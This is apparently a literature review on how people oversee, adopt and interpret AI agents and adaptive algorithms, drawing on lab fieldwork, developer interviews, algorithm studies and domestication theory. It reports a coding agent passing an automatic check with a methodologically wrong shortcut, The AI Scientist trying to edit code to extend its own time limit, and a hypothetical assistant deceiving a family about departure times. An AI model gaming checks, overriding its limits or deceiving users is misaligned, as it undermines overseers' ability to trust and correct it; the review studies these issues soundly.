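Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, report fieldwork on people who supervise agents. Their study, for the research institute Data & Society, centers on a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. They present three cases, using fieldnotes from October to December 2025, but do not say how many people or agent runs the cases draw on. The laboratory's team sets a task, lets the agent run without watching it continuously, and examines the output and logs afterwards.

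In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to average the speeds for each fly and then across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Like the copier that produced four copies of the wrong thing, the agent passed the only automatic check, because its answer fell within the range that the test accepted. The team discovered the mistake when they reviewed the run, and the fieldnotes describe the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

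Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging forward. Ryo, the lead researcher, first plots the movement of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they don't, there is an error. But the plot can look right even when the labels are wrong. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without correcting for the difference can attach every label to the neighboring video frame.

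Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what an agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. In their view, companies offer pause buttons and approval prompts but do much less to help users understand what they are approving. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A user who has to approve work like this may take the blame for a failure they had no real chance to prevent. Passi and Singh therefore want the companies that build agents and the organizations that deploy them to share responsibility for supervision.

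The fly case is convincing evidence that checking an answer can miss a bad method. It can't show how often this happens, because the laboratory's job is to look for failures and Passi and Singh chose cases that illustrate them. They also say that better agents will fail less often but may be harder to supervise, since people stop paying attention to a machine that is usually right. This is plausible, but a few months of fieldwork in one laboratory can't establish it.

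### Developers who trust the plan

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they supervise agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Interviews show what people say they do, which may differ from what an observer would see.

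These developers supervised agents mostly before and after a run, and rarely watched one at work. Beforehand, they restricted what the agent could delete, worked out a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. Afterwards, they reviewed the code, which was slow because they had not written it. If they asked the agent to fix one fault, they often felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. One developer found that giving better information to an agent that had gone wrong did not correct it, so it was easier to stop it and start again.

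They also took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and several treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done. One reported looking at the plan and the result and not caring what happened in between. Suchman had criticized the copier's designers for assuming much the same about people, that someone who has a plan must be carrying it out. The fly case shows the risk of assuming this about agents. A reviewer who read a plan to average each fly's speed, and then saw a plausible answer, would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had used only one fly.

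Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers didn't need to monitor agents live because they gave them small, quick tasks. That may have changed now that agents can complete much longer tasks. A developer who hands over a week's work at once has to either trust the agent for longer or find another way to check its work.

### Whether agents require new methods

Ethnographers have started to use agents themselves. Artz, a business anthropologist, ran three agents on the same set of interviews. One looked for organizational habits, another for links between technology and social arrangements, and the third for power and whose interests the technology served. Artz then decided which of their disagreements were worth pursuing and combined the results into a single analysis.

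Artz calls the arrival of agents a "rupture" for the field because software can now interpret throughout a project instead of performing one operation at a time. In Artz's view, studies of how organizations adopt technology can continue much as before, but it is no longer clear where anthropological knowledge comes from when agents do some of the interpreting. Artz leaves open whether existing theory can deal with this.

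Artz's working day did change, but the evidence for a rupture is Artz's own experience with software Artz built. Artz does not compare the result with a human team's analysis of the interviews. The case for new methods is stronger than the case for new theory, because researchers can rerun an agent under changed conditions, which Suchman could not do with a first-time user. Artz still relies on Suchman to explain what the agents' apparent independence conceals.

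Other ethnographers are more worried about their jobs. Korkman and St. Gray (2026), in *AI Shifting the Dynamics of Agency*, summarize two group discussions held in September 2025 at EPIC, a conference for ethnographers who work in industry. The organizers wanted to discuss how agents affect the people who use a company's products, but participants kept returning to their own positions, including pressure from executives to cut staff and the loss of the entry-level work through which beginners learn. They also wanted people to be able to argue with an automated system and overturn its decisions, which one participant said "we haven't managed in 40 years". The discussions are evidence of what this profession fears and wants, but they did not involve observing agents in use.

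### Machines that revise their plans

An obvious reply to Suchman is that the copier was primitive. It could move back and forth among steps its designers had written, but it could not invent one. A current agent writes and revises its own plan, so it relates to plans more as Suchman's users did than as her copier did. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues complained that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off "on a tangent", which the copier's help system could not do.

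This answers part of Suchman's criticism. She objected to building machines on the theory that plans control action, and agents don't depend on that theory. But an agent that adapts to its circumstances may not adapt in the way its user wants. Passi and Singh describe The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that was supposed to keep its experiments within a time limit. When some ran over, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

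Suchman's other criticism was that the expert system could not follow people's actions because it had too little access to what they were doing. She recalled this in an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*. Much of this obstacle is gone now that users can tell an agent in ordinary language what they have done. On one of Suchman's tapes, two users had finished their loose master copy, but the copier kept giving them instructions to prepare a bound document. One of them opened and shut the lid in the hope that "it'll think we're done". With a current agent, she could say that they had finished that part.

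Agents still miss whatever nobody types, records or puts in a file, such as a puzzled look or a remark to a colleague. A camera and a microphone would capture some of that. How much an agent can perceive therefore depends partly on engineering and will keep changing.

Better perception would not necessarily have prevented the mistake with the flies, because the agent already had the data. Passi and Singh do not make clear whether the prompt stated the laboratory's rule about averaging. If it didn't, the agent lacked something that every scientist in the room knew, and Suchman's point about access applies to unwritten standards as well as to physical surroundings. If it did, the agent took a shortcut despite the instruction. More cameras would not fix that, and researchers would need to look for the cause in the model's training.

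### How much help an agent needs

All these researchers found people preparing, checking or correcting the work of agents, which is to be expected because they studied people whose work involves agents. In Artz's case, the software requires a person to direct and approve each stage, so that person's presence does not show whether the agent could have managed alone. To measure how much help an agent needs, researchers have to keep the task the same and vary the help.

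The biologists came close to doing this when they argued about how much to put in a prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the form of the answer. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, background and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test and give the agent credit for the scientists' reasoning. In one small experiment, Ryo found that the agent did "a little worse" with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run.

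If that result holds up, much of the guidance was unnecessary for this task. But Passi and Singh give no scores, and one small experiment can't settle the question. Repeating the comparison across many tasks and several generations of models would show whether agents need less help over time or people just give it at a different stage. Presto's records allow a rough version of this comparison between two versions of its ordering system.

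Ethnographers would still have a role in such a measurement, because someone has to decide what counts as help and as success. Experimenters who scored only the final number would have recorded the agent's use of a single fly as a task completed without help.

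## What earlier studies of adaptive algorithms offer

Suchman's photocopier behaved the same way however often people used it. Search engines and social media feeds adjust to what people click on, and their owners keep changing them. In the 2010s, scholars in STS, anthropology and media studies began examining such software, and their work became known as critical algorithm studies. By the time companies began selling AI agents, these scholars had spent about a decade studying technologies that change while in use.

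Gillespie (2014), in *The Relevance of Algorithms*, argued that search engines, feeds and recommendation systems increasingly select what information people consider relevant. Relevance has no objectively correct measure, so every ranking depends on somebody's judgment about what matters. Gillespie also observed that the software influences what people publish. They add hashtags, for instance, so that the software will recognize and promote their posts.

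### Software that is never finished

The anthropologist Nick Seaver questioned whether there is a single thing called "the algorithm" to study. At a music recommendation company that Seaver calls Whisper, a team of six built software that generates playlists. One engineer would change how much popularity or tempo counted, listen to the result, and ask a teammate to listen too. If it sounded good, the team's manager tried it, then the rest of the company, then small groups of users, and finally everyone. Anyone along the way could object, and test users could cause a change to be dropped by listening less, even if they didn't know about it. Seaver concluded that algorithms are a form of culture, made of human choices and habits. On this view, when a system seems to run without people, looking at more of the system will reveal them.

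The software may also differ from one user to the next. In slides about experiments at Microsoft, Dmitriev (2016) explained that each user of the search engine Bing was in more than 30 experiments at once. If each experiment compares two versions of a feature, 30 experiments give more than a billion (2<sup>30</sup>) possible combinations.

SCOT's concept of closure fits Microsoft and Whisper poorly, because both kept their designs open on purpose. Whisper's test users also don't fit SCOT's definition of a relevant social group, because they could reverse a design decision without expressing any view of the software. A researcher who looked only for groups that talk about the artifact would miss them.

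### Users who write for the feed

Other users have strong views about the software and act on them. In *The algorithmic imaginary*, Bucher (2016) asked how people's beliefs about Facebook's feed affect what they do there. Over nine months from October 2014, Bucher searched Twitter for remarks about the Facebook algorithm, contacted 47 people who had made them, and emailed questions to the 25 who agreed.

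An independent musician, called Michael in the study, believed that few people will see a post unless it gets likes and comments within about ten minutes. He chose the day carefully when he announced a new album, and used phrases such as "wow!", but got 35 plays and no downloads. Lena, who had moved from rural Texas to New York, posted more about the Democrats because her feed kept showing conservative posts. Lucas went out of his way to like and comment on friends' posts so that more people would see them. Jessa tried to confuse the system by liking contradictory things.

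Facebook's ranking software learns from users' activity, so Bucher argues that users' beliefs about the software help shape it. The beliefs don't have to be true. If thousands of musicians think cheerful words help their posts rank higher, the software will have more cheerful posts to rank, whether or not it ranked such posts higher before.

The interviews are good evidence for the first half of this loop, that beliefs change behavior, at least among people who care enough about the algorithm to tweet about it. Many people don't care that much. Eslami and colleagues' 2015 study of 40 Facebook users, which Bucher cites, found that 62.5% did not even know that Facebook selected what appeared in their feeds. The second half, that the changed behavior alters the ranking, is an inference from how machine learning works. Facebook could test it by training its software with and without the posts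 of users like Michael, but an outside researcher could not.

### Programs that trade with one another

Facebook's software responds mainly to people, while programs in financial markets respond mostly to other programs, and much faster than anyone can follow. In *How Algorithms Interact*, MacKenzie (2019) studied these programs through 185 interviews, mainly in Chicago and New York, with people who write, use and regulate trading software. MacKenzie, one of the founders of social-shaping theory, drew on more than 300 interviews for his later book on the subject, according to GARP.

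Many of the programs do high-frequency trading, buying and selling huge quantities very quickly for a tiny profit on each trade. They rarely communicate directly, but interact through an order book, an exchange's electronic list of bids to buy and offers to sell. Suppose the highest bid for a share is $44.99 and the lowest offer is $45.00. A program that has placed both earns one cent a share if both go through. Most exchanges fill orders at the same price in the sequence they arrive, so a program too far back in the queue may never trade. Trading firms therefore pay to keep their servers in the same building as the exchange's.

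Programs also use the order book to predict prices, since a large surplus of offers to sell suggests that the price will fall. A simple program counts the shares on each side, giving less weight to those further from the best price. Suppose buyers want 500 shares at $44.99 and sellers offer 500 at $45.00. Someone then offers another 2,000 at $45.01 without intending to sell them. At half weight these count as 1,000, so the program counts 1,500 shares on offer against 500 wanted, predicts a fall, and sells. Whoever placed the false offer can buy at the lower price, cancel the offer, and sell when the price recovers.

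Traders call it spoofing when someone places an order that they want other programs to count but nobody to accept. Programmers try to defend against it. One told MacKenzie that his firm's programs gave less weight to a single big order than to several small ones of the same total size, because the big one was more likely to be fake. Another firm became suspicious of orders that someone kept enlarging, because each change sent the order to the back of the queue. A trader who wanted to buy or sell would avoid that, but it suits a spoofer because the order is less likely to be accepted there.

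MacKenzie compares all this to the sociologist Erving Goffman's "interaction order", the habits and rules people follow when dealing with each other face to face, including how they queue and deceive. He also finds that people and institutions influence the programs from outside. After the first US criminal prosecution for spoofing began in October 2014, one firm saw much less of it within three weeks. In foreign exchange, big banks persuaded trading venues to give the banks' programs up to a second to back out of a trade. This made some of their faster rivals' strategies unprofitable, so the rivals changed how they traded. Social-shaping theorists would expect both results, although the first depends on one trader's account.

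### The flash crash

MacKenzie accepts that a single trading program can be seen as a delegate of the people behind it, much as Latour sees a speed bump as a delegate of the engineers. But he argues that the whole collection of interacting programs is not a delegate of anyone. On 6 May 2010, such a collection briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars in market value.

Two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and released their findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). Markets were already nervous that day about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., according to the extract in TraderPlanet, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it held. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow the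 S&P 500 share index. The company left the selling to a program that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time (WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

This rule works if high volume means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it didn't. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, but soon began selling too. The volume rose, and the fund's program responded by selling more. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the official timings. The futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of all trading. They bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, because they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth.

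The selling spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from the shares' values moments earlier, and some shares sold for a penny or for $100,000. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported doubts among traders about the official explanation, and MacKenzie found people still arguing about the causes six years later. After a similar event in the market for US government bonds on 15 October 2014, regulators from five agencies spent months studying twelve minutes of trading but could not fully identify what had driven it.

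If the official account is roughly right, somebody chose a program that ignored price, though nobody designed the crash. Social-shaping theories can explain that choice, and a price limit might have stopped the fund's selling. The theories have more difficulty explaining the effect of that choice, because it depended on how hundreds of other programs responded. Still, those programs could help cause a crash without planning or seeking one. An agent that surprises its makers therefore does not by itself pose a new problem for theories of technology.

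The crash also shows the limits of fieldwork. MacKenzie visited a data center in Chicago where trading programs were running, but he could not see them interact. One interviewee warned him that people may be honestly mistaken about what their programs are doing. Market data could correct such mistakes, but academics usually receive it without the account numbers that would show who placed each order.

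### Power without responsibility

Campolo and Crawford (2020) argue in *Enchanted Determinism* that the people who profit from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, may also avoid blame when nobody can explain what the software did. Its promoters call the results superhuman, while its developers have little theory to explain why it works so well. They write that people see such systems as "enchanted, beyond the known world, yet deterministic" (quoted in a review in boundary 2 online). A bank could discourage a rejected borrower from appealing by saying that its model is more accurate than any loan officer. If the bank adds that nobody knows why the model rejected the application, the borrower will also find it hard to know what to appeal against.

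Campolo and Crawford's warning applies even if the accuracy isn't exaggerated. A model that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong about this borrower. Accountability depends more on whether somebody can check the individual result than on the model's overall accuracy. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so mathematicians don't need to understand the model that found it. The borrower has no such test. Finding out whether they would repay the loan may take years, and is possible only if someone lends them the money.

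Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, argues that companies keep AI systems opaque largely because doing so is profitable, not because complexity makes transparency impossible. Trading firms do guard their code closely. But MacKenzie reports that researchers employed by regulators, who can see the account numbers, still found the interactions almost impossible to untangle. Forcing companies to disclose more would help outsiders investigate but would not guarantee an explanation.

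### What agents add

Scholars of algorithms thus have useful ways to study software that adapts, responds to its own effects and has hidden workings. They do not agree on how to extend these to newer AI. Nelson cites the trading research as an example of the theoretical innovation social scientists need, but thinks most of the theory has yet to be developed. Solaroli and Garzonio (2026), in *A Sociological Eye on AI*, review recent work on generative AI and call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no settled framework. They treat the agency of these systems as spread across models, data, designers and users, and as "obviously without intentionality or consciousness". They give no argument that the systems lack intentionality, which is less obvious for a machine that makes plans.

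Most trading programs in MacKenzie's study can only submit, cancel or sometimes modify an order. He thinks they may nevertheless act more strategically than people can in these markets. But people worked out most of the strategies beforehand, and he was surprised by how little the fastest programs used machine learning to predict prices. If an exchange had refused the mutual fund's orders in 2010, the fund's program would presumably not have tried anything else. An AI agent whose goal is to protect the fund from losses might look for another exchange or a different kind of contract. A researcher studying that agent would need to know its goal as well as the signals it reacts to, and could learn about the goal by blocking one option and seeing what the agent tries instead.

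The feedback that Bucher described changes when a system can use language. Facebook's users had to guess how the feed worked, whereas a chatbot will give an explanation of how it works to anyone who asks. If users believe the explanation, they may change what they type, and the company may use those conversations to train the next model. Beliefs that came from the chatbot would then influence its successor. Researchers would need to find out where users got their beliefs as well as what they believe.

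The largest change from earlier algorithms is that AI agents now write software, including some of the software that companies use to build later models. MacKenzie notes that interacting with other programs usually affects what a trading program does without changing its text. When Whisper's code changed, people made the changes. Finding a person somewhere in Seaver's bigger loop reveals little about who is making the decisions. Whisper's procedure suggests a more informative test, since it consisted of a series of points at which somebody could reject a change. Researchers could list the equivalent points at an AI company, find out which of them software now handles, and count how often people reject changes at the others.

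## How people fit adaptive assistants into homes and workplaces

People who buy an AI product can rarely reject a change to its code, but they decide where to put it, what to use it for and when to switch it off. Domestication theory is about these decisions. Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley set it out in 1992, in the first chapter of *Consuming Technologies* (2003 edition). They argued that every household has a "moral economy", meaning that it buys the same goods as its neighbors but gives them a place and a purpose according to its own values. A home computer could be a games machine, a help with schoolwork or a way of bringing the office home. Few families could change how the computer worked, but Silverstone and his co-authors thought that its role in the home often changed more than the family's routines did, despite fears that it would upset family life.

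*Roger Silverstone's legacies* (Haddon, 2007) traces the word "domestication" to the taming of wild animals. Domestication theory has four overlapping phases. Appropriation is how a technology comes into the home, objectification is where people put it, incorporation is how they fit it into their routines, and conversion is how they show it to others and, by doing so, express something about themselves. The original project included case studies of 20 families, but the researchers had difficulty making most of them available, so the first evidence for the theory is hard to check.

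### A smart speaker in four phases

For *Externalized Domestication*, Brause and Blank interviewed 12 users of smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo in the summer of 2018. The interviews include examples of all four phases of domestication. Andrew meant to buy one or two speakers but bought more so that he could follow a podcast from room to room (appropriation). Lucas put one in the bathroom to record ideas he had in the shower (objectification). Adam's household had said "good night house" every evening for about a year to turn off the downstairs lights and amplifiers and turn on the bedroom lights (incorporation). Peter set one up for a friend of about 89 who kept falling, so that she could call him for help (conversion).

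Brause and Blank had already added "externalization" to domestication theory to describe the effect that networked devices have on each other's domestication. For example, Adam's speaker affected how his household used its lights, and Peter's connected two homes. This is a modest change to the theory because the speakers still acted mostly on command. Seven of the 12 users described themselves as good with technology, so custom commands like Adam's were probably less common in other homes.

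### An assistant that remembers

Now suppose that Adam's household replaces the speaker with one whose assistant remembers conversations and can use the family's email, calendar and grocery account. Appropriation no longer ends when the family buys the speaker, because the company can change the assistant's behavior overnight with a remote update. Some users of companion chatbots have protested such changes. Objectification is also harder to locate, since the speaker stays on a shelf while the company may keep the memory on its own servers and make it available on each family member's phone.

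Incorporation now works in both directions, because the family builds a routine around the assistant and the assistant learns that routine. If they eat pizza on Fridays, it might order one before anybody asks. Conversion used to depend on what the family chose to tell outsiders, but an assistant that writes to the dentist selects some of that information itself.

Domestication theory can account for most of this by treating domestication as a process that never finishes. What the assistant does while nobody is using it is harder to account for, because domestication researchers study use. If the assistant cancels an order overnight, there is no use to observe, and an interviewer will learn about it only if someone in the family noticed.

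### What studies of homes have found

The longest recent study of a voice assistant at home, Senette's *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), analyzed nine months of logs from one adult with Down syndrome who used an Amazon speaker. Most months had 600 to 850 interactions, or about 20 to 28 a day. The median household in an earlier study cited by Brause and Blank gave 4.1 commands a day. Music was the most common request, and use peaked between six and seven in the evening. The speaker also started some exchanges, with reminders to take medication or to put on glasses before going out.

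Senette concludes that the speaker gradually became part of daily life. The steady monthly totals are good evidence that the habit lasted, but not that it grew. The speaker was off throughout August 2025, and September was the busiest month. Senette suggests that renewed interest may explain the September peak but draws no causal conclusion.

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates over an academic year, 10,536 messages in all. They found five kinds of use: getting work done, treating ChatGPT as a social companion, diagnosing and repairing its mistakes, reflecting on one's own understanding, and working out how far to trust it. The same student moved between these uses within a semester. The researchers conclude that students domesticate ChatGPT through continuing negotiation and learn to use it largely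 by recovering from its failures. Logs are a more reliable record than memory of what the students typed, but they don't show why they typed it or what they did with the answers.

*Beyond the Hype* (Joy, Sheehan and Ammari, 2025) found that products sold as autonomous assistants fared worse. It draws on interviews with nine early adopters, all men, in the second half of 2024. Most owned the Rabbit R1, a small device whose maker promised that it would learn to operate their apps for them. When one owner asked it to play anything except the Beatles, it played the Beatles. The most satisfied users combined several narrow tools instead of relying on one "second self". The findings are convincing for those products but are a poor guide to current agents.

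Joy and colleagues also cite a larger study by Xu and Li, who surveyed 354 voice assistant users twice. People who used an assistant mainly for practical tasks later confided in it less and treated it less as a companion, while those who already chatted with it tended to continue. These results suggest that people don't necessarily come to see a useful assistant as a friend.

Many other studies end before a habit has time to form.

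| Study | What people used | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *VoCa* (2026) | A voice assistant with a visual canvas, on their own devices | 5 days |
| *ELLA* (2026) | A storytelling robot, in the homes of ten children | 8 days |
| *Having Lunch Now* (2025) | A chatbot that started a conversation each morning and evening | 2 weeks |
| *More than Decision Support* (2026) | Chatbots consulted about health, by 25 people who wrote 587 diary entries | 4 weeks |

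Studies of this length can show how people begin to use a system, but not whether they continue after the novelty wears off or an update changes it. The health study also gave people a small incentive to consult a chatbot, because it paid $1.50 for each valid diary entry and nothing for a day without a consultation.

Interviewing only early adopters can give a misleading picture of how well a device fits into a home, because they chose the product and their partners, children and visitors may not have. Brause and Blank mention a news report about a man who used smart speakers and connected devices to spy on his wife. If researchers had interviewed only him, he might have said that the devices fitted perfectly into the home.

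### The domestication gap

The stakes are higher when an adaptive system helps drive a car. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 Americans who had owned a semi-autonomous car for at least six months. These cars can steer and control their speed, but the driver must be ready to take over. The drivers had worked out where the software was useful, such as on a monotonous highway commute, and where to avoid it, such as on a crowded boardwalk.

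Users found it much harder to explain what the car did. One had seen it swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Another decided that it avoided only things that looked like traffic cones, though the swerve around the deer suggests otherwise. Perry and Ammari call this tension a "domestication gap", in which people need to fit an AI system into daily life but can't understand how it produces its behavior, and they attribute it to machine learning.

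However, people have always domesticated things they don't understand. Few families could explain how their television worked, but they knew what would happen when they pressed a button. The drivers' worst complaint was also about prediction, because their cars sometimes braked suddenly for no visible reason. One driver mentioned "the latest bout" of sudden braking, which Perry and Ammari think may have followed a software update. A company could help by telling drivers what each update changed, even if nobody could explain the neural network. Thirteen of the 16 drivers interviewed were men and 12 drove Teslas, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is across drivers or manufacturers.

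### Who domesticates whom

One answer is that people and assistants domesticate each other. In *Joint journeys*, Hector (2025) used video and audio recordings from German households to study how people talk to smart speakers. Users adjust their language to what the device can handle, and the device becomes personalized to them. In *Human and Non-Human Agency as Practical Accomplishment*, Habscheid, Hector and Hrncal (2023) argue that a smart speaker's agency also depends on the conversation, since users can treat it as an agent at one moment and withdraw that standing at the next. This standing resembles Anicker and colleagues' license to act, but a household can grant and revoke it within a single conversation.

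The other answer is that the company domesticates the household. Joy and colleagues use the term "pre-domestication" for the films, advertisements and friendly voices that make a technology seem familiar before anyone brings it home. A video of Rabbit's launch, in which its device appeared to order food and plan a trip, drew more than four million views in a week. Designers can also plan for the later phases. *Living with technology* (2018) applies all four phases of domestication to online shopping, including where on the refrigerator to put the ordering screen. Perry and Ammari argue that carmakers treat drivers as sources of data. Only one Tesla owner in their study could obtain her car's logs, and she could because she lived in California, which gives residents a right to their data.

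The second answer explains updates and data collection better, but it makes companies look more effective than they are. Rabbit's marketing persuaded people to buy its device, but one buyer was soon looking forward to a class-action lawsuit. Another returned a similar product, the Humane AI Pin. Households can still refuse an assistant, but returning it or switching it off rejects the whole product when they may object to only one change in its behavior.

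Some cases fit both answers. One driver's car jerked whenever it reached the gravel road to his home. He repeatedly pressed a button that sent a recording to the manufacturer's engineers, and an update eventually improved how the car drove there. He could not tell whether his reports had helped. If they had, he changed the car, but only because the company had provided the button and chosen to act on his reports.

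Researchers could separate the household's influence from the company's by giving the same assistant to many households and logging its behavior for a year. If the assistants gradually diverged, the households would be shaping them. If they all changed in the same week, the company would be the more likely cause. An assistant that plans might also change the household to complete its task. If a family told it to get everyone to school on time, it might give them a false departure time because that worked best. None of these studies reports such behavior, and most of the devices they covered could not have done it.

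### Agents at work

Haddon notes that researchers had extended the theory to workplaces by 2005. Employees have less freedom than households because someone else often chooses their tools or sets the pace. Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate student workers at an American university between May and September 2025 for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026). All but one used language models, even though users described harm to their writing, thinking and skills.

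Viana and colleagues describe a cycle in students' use of language models that repeats with each new failure. A failure, such as an invented fact, exposes a risk. The student finds a way to limit the risk, such as checking every answer, and then a reason to keep using the model, such as saving time or keeping up with colleagues. Viana and colleagues argue that language models keep changing, whereas older technologies eventually became routine.

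Earlier theorists were less committed than this suggests to the idea that people's use of a technology settles for good. Perry and Ammari quote Lie and Sørensen, who wrote in 1996 that people may domesticate an artifact again when their routines or needs change. Now the product can change while the person's life stays the same. Viana and colleagues also conclude that continued use is a form of compliance. The interviews make the pressure to keep up believable, but they can't separate its effect from that of the tools' usefulness. Comparing departments that expect students to use AI with departments that don't would be a better test.

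In the best-known theory of technology in organizations, Wanda Orlikowski argued in 2000 that people create a technology's structure through how they regularly use it. If two offices install the same shared calendar, one might use it to arrange meetings and the other to see who leaves early. Through these uses, the two staffs would produce different rules about time and trust.

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, studies groups of agents that divide a job among themselves. A planner agent splits the job into parts, other agents do them, and a reviewer agent checks the result. The planner's output can become the task structure for the other agents, and the reviewer's criticism can become the standard for a decision. A lawyer who receives a contract review from such a group therefore inherits a way of organizing work that no person created by using the software. Orlikowski's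 defenders can reply that people chose the agents' roles and wrote their instructions. This reply is good when the arrangement is fixed, but weaker for what Liu calls the adaptive form, in which software also chooses the arrangement for each task.

Liu compares these arrangements using a measure of efficiency:

$$CE = \frac{Q \times P(S)}{1 + \lambda \times \text{Cost}}$$

Here *Q* is the quality of the work, *P(S)* is the probability of success, and *λ* sets how heavily costs count. The costs include computing, checking and what Liu calls "contextual transaction cost", the cost of keeping information usable as it passes from one agent to another. For example, a planner's summary may leave out a detail that the next agent needs.

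In a simulation of 8,000 invented tasks, agents organized as a committee scored 12.7 points below a single agent, and the adaptive form scored 11.4 points above it. But Liu wrote the simulation's rules, including one that makes coordination harder when tasks are closely connected, so the ranking partly reflects those assumptions. The ranking was different in 48 runs with commercial models on tasks such as software repair and legal review, where a single agent scored 81 for efficiency and the adaptive form scored 54. Agents sharing a common memory produced slightly better work than the single agent (94 against 92 for quality) but cost much more. These were small models from 2025, and stronger ones might give different results.

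No employees took part in Liu's research, which Liu presents as preparation for field studies, not a substitute for them. The agents' logs can record every handoff, so a fieldworker could use them to count how often people change the planner's division of the work and how often they correct only the final result. The software developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 usually worked out a plan with the agent first, so people still had a large part in structuring the work at that time.

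## How chatbots take part in settling what they are

People who use chatbots at home and at work decide what the chatbots are for and form conflicting opinions about what they are. SCOT was designed to study such disputes, and a researcher could start as Pinch and Bijker did with the bicycle, by identifying the relevant social groups and what each one takes the artifact to be. Unlike a bicycle, though, a chatbot will answer when people ask what it is, in words its developer trained it to use.

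### How ELIZA's users overruled its designer

The first chatbot, ELIZA, already meant different things to different people. It imitated a client-centered conversation, in which a therapist mostly encourages the client to keep talking (Linnemann and Reimann, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence as a New Field of Activity for Applied Social Psychology*). *Counterfeit People, Tools, and Kami*, an essay on how people think about AI agents, repeats the best-known story about ELIZA, in which Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

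SCOT explains this well. A designer's interpretation is one among several, and Weizenbaum could not impose his skeptical interpretation even on someone who knew how the program worked. The story is weaker evidence about what the secretary believed. She used ELIZA as a confidant, but she may not have believed it understood her. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them.

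### Six groups, and more than six meanings

A first attempt at a SCOT analysis of chatbots might look like this.

| Group | What a chatbot is to them | Their problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| Companion users | A listener | The company can change it overnight |
| Office users | A tool or an assistant | It invents facts |
| Developers | A tool, a colleague, or possibly something with interests of its own | Users may trust it too little or too much |
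| Regulators | A product that people may mistake for a person | It may harm children, and its owner may disown what it says |
| Critics | A text predictor, or a fake person | Companies profit from the resemblance to people |
| Risk researchers | A system that may pursue the wrong goals | Its account of itself may be false |

According to *Counterfeit People, Tools, and Kami*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called chatbots "counterfeit people" and compared them to counterfeit money, which does its harm by making people trust real money less.

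The table makes the groups look more unified than they are. Developers, for instance, don't agree on one meaning. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, describes AI systems as "sequence completion engines, internally hollow". Anthropic has written that it isn't sure whether its model Claude is a moral patient, meaning something whose interests count morally. Even a single document can contain several meanings. In OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the rules the company published for its models in October 2025, the assistant is "fundamentally a tool", should sound like a colleague by default, and is "a matrix of numbers, after all".

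Individual users are also inconsistent about what chatbots are. *Tool, Assistant, or Partner?*, a qualitative study of the roles people give ChatGPT, found contradictions in when they treat it as humanlike. *Counterfeit People, Tools, and Kami* deliberately combines two views, recommending that we think of agents as something like kami, the spirits that inhabit rivers, trees and tools in the Japanese religion Shinto, while still treating them as tools in law so that people stay responsible. Because the same person can want a tool in the morning and a listener at night, it may work better to group chatbot use by occasion than by user.

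### What companies train chatbots to say

OpenAI once wanted its models to deny being conscious. It later changed its guidance to have them express uncertainty instead, which Diacoumis welcomed in a forum post. Under the October 2025 version, a model was not to raise the subject itself or make confident claims either way, and OpenAI marked both "Yes, I am conscious" and "No, I am not conscious" as violations. If a user pressed, the model was to say that people disagree. OpenAI called this answer "a practical choice", which it thought reflected scientific consensus and which researchers could easily remove.

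The rules about feelings were harder to apply. The assistant was supposed to answer pleasantries naturally without pretending to have feelings. In one example, a user who feels a bit sad asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI approved the reply that it was "chugging along as always". It rejected a joke about cosmic rays getting the assistant down, because that pretended to have feelings, and a plain statement that the assistant had none, because that sounded unnatural. The approved reply can satisfy both users who suspect the assistant is conscious and users who are sure it isn't. The guidance thus preserved interpretive flexibility, whether or not OpenAI meant it to.

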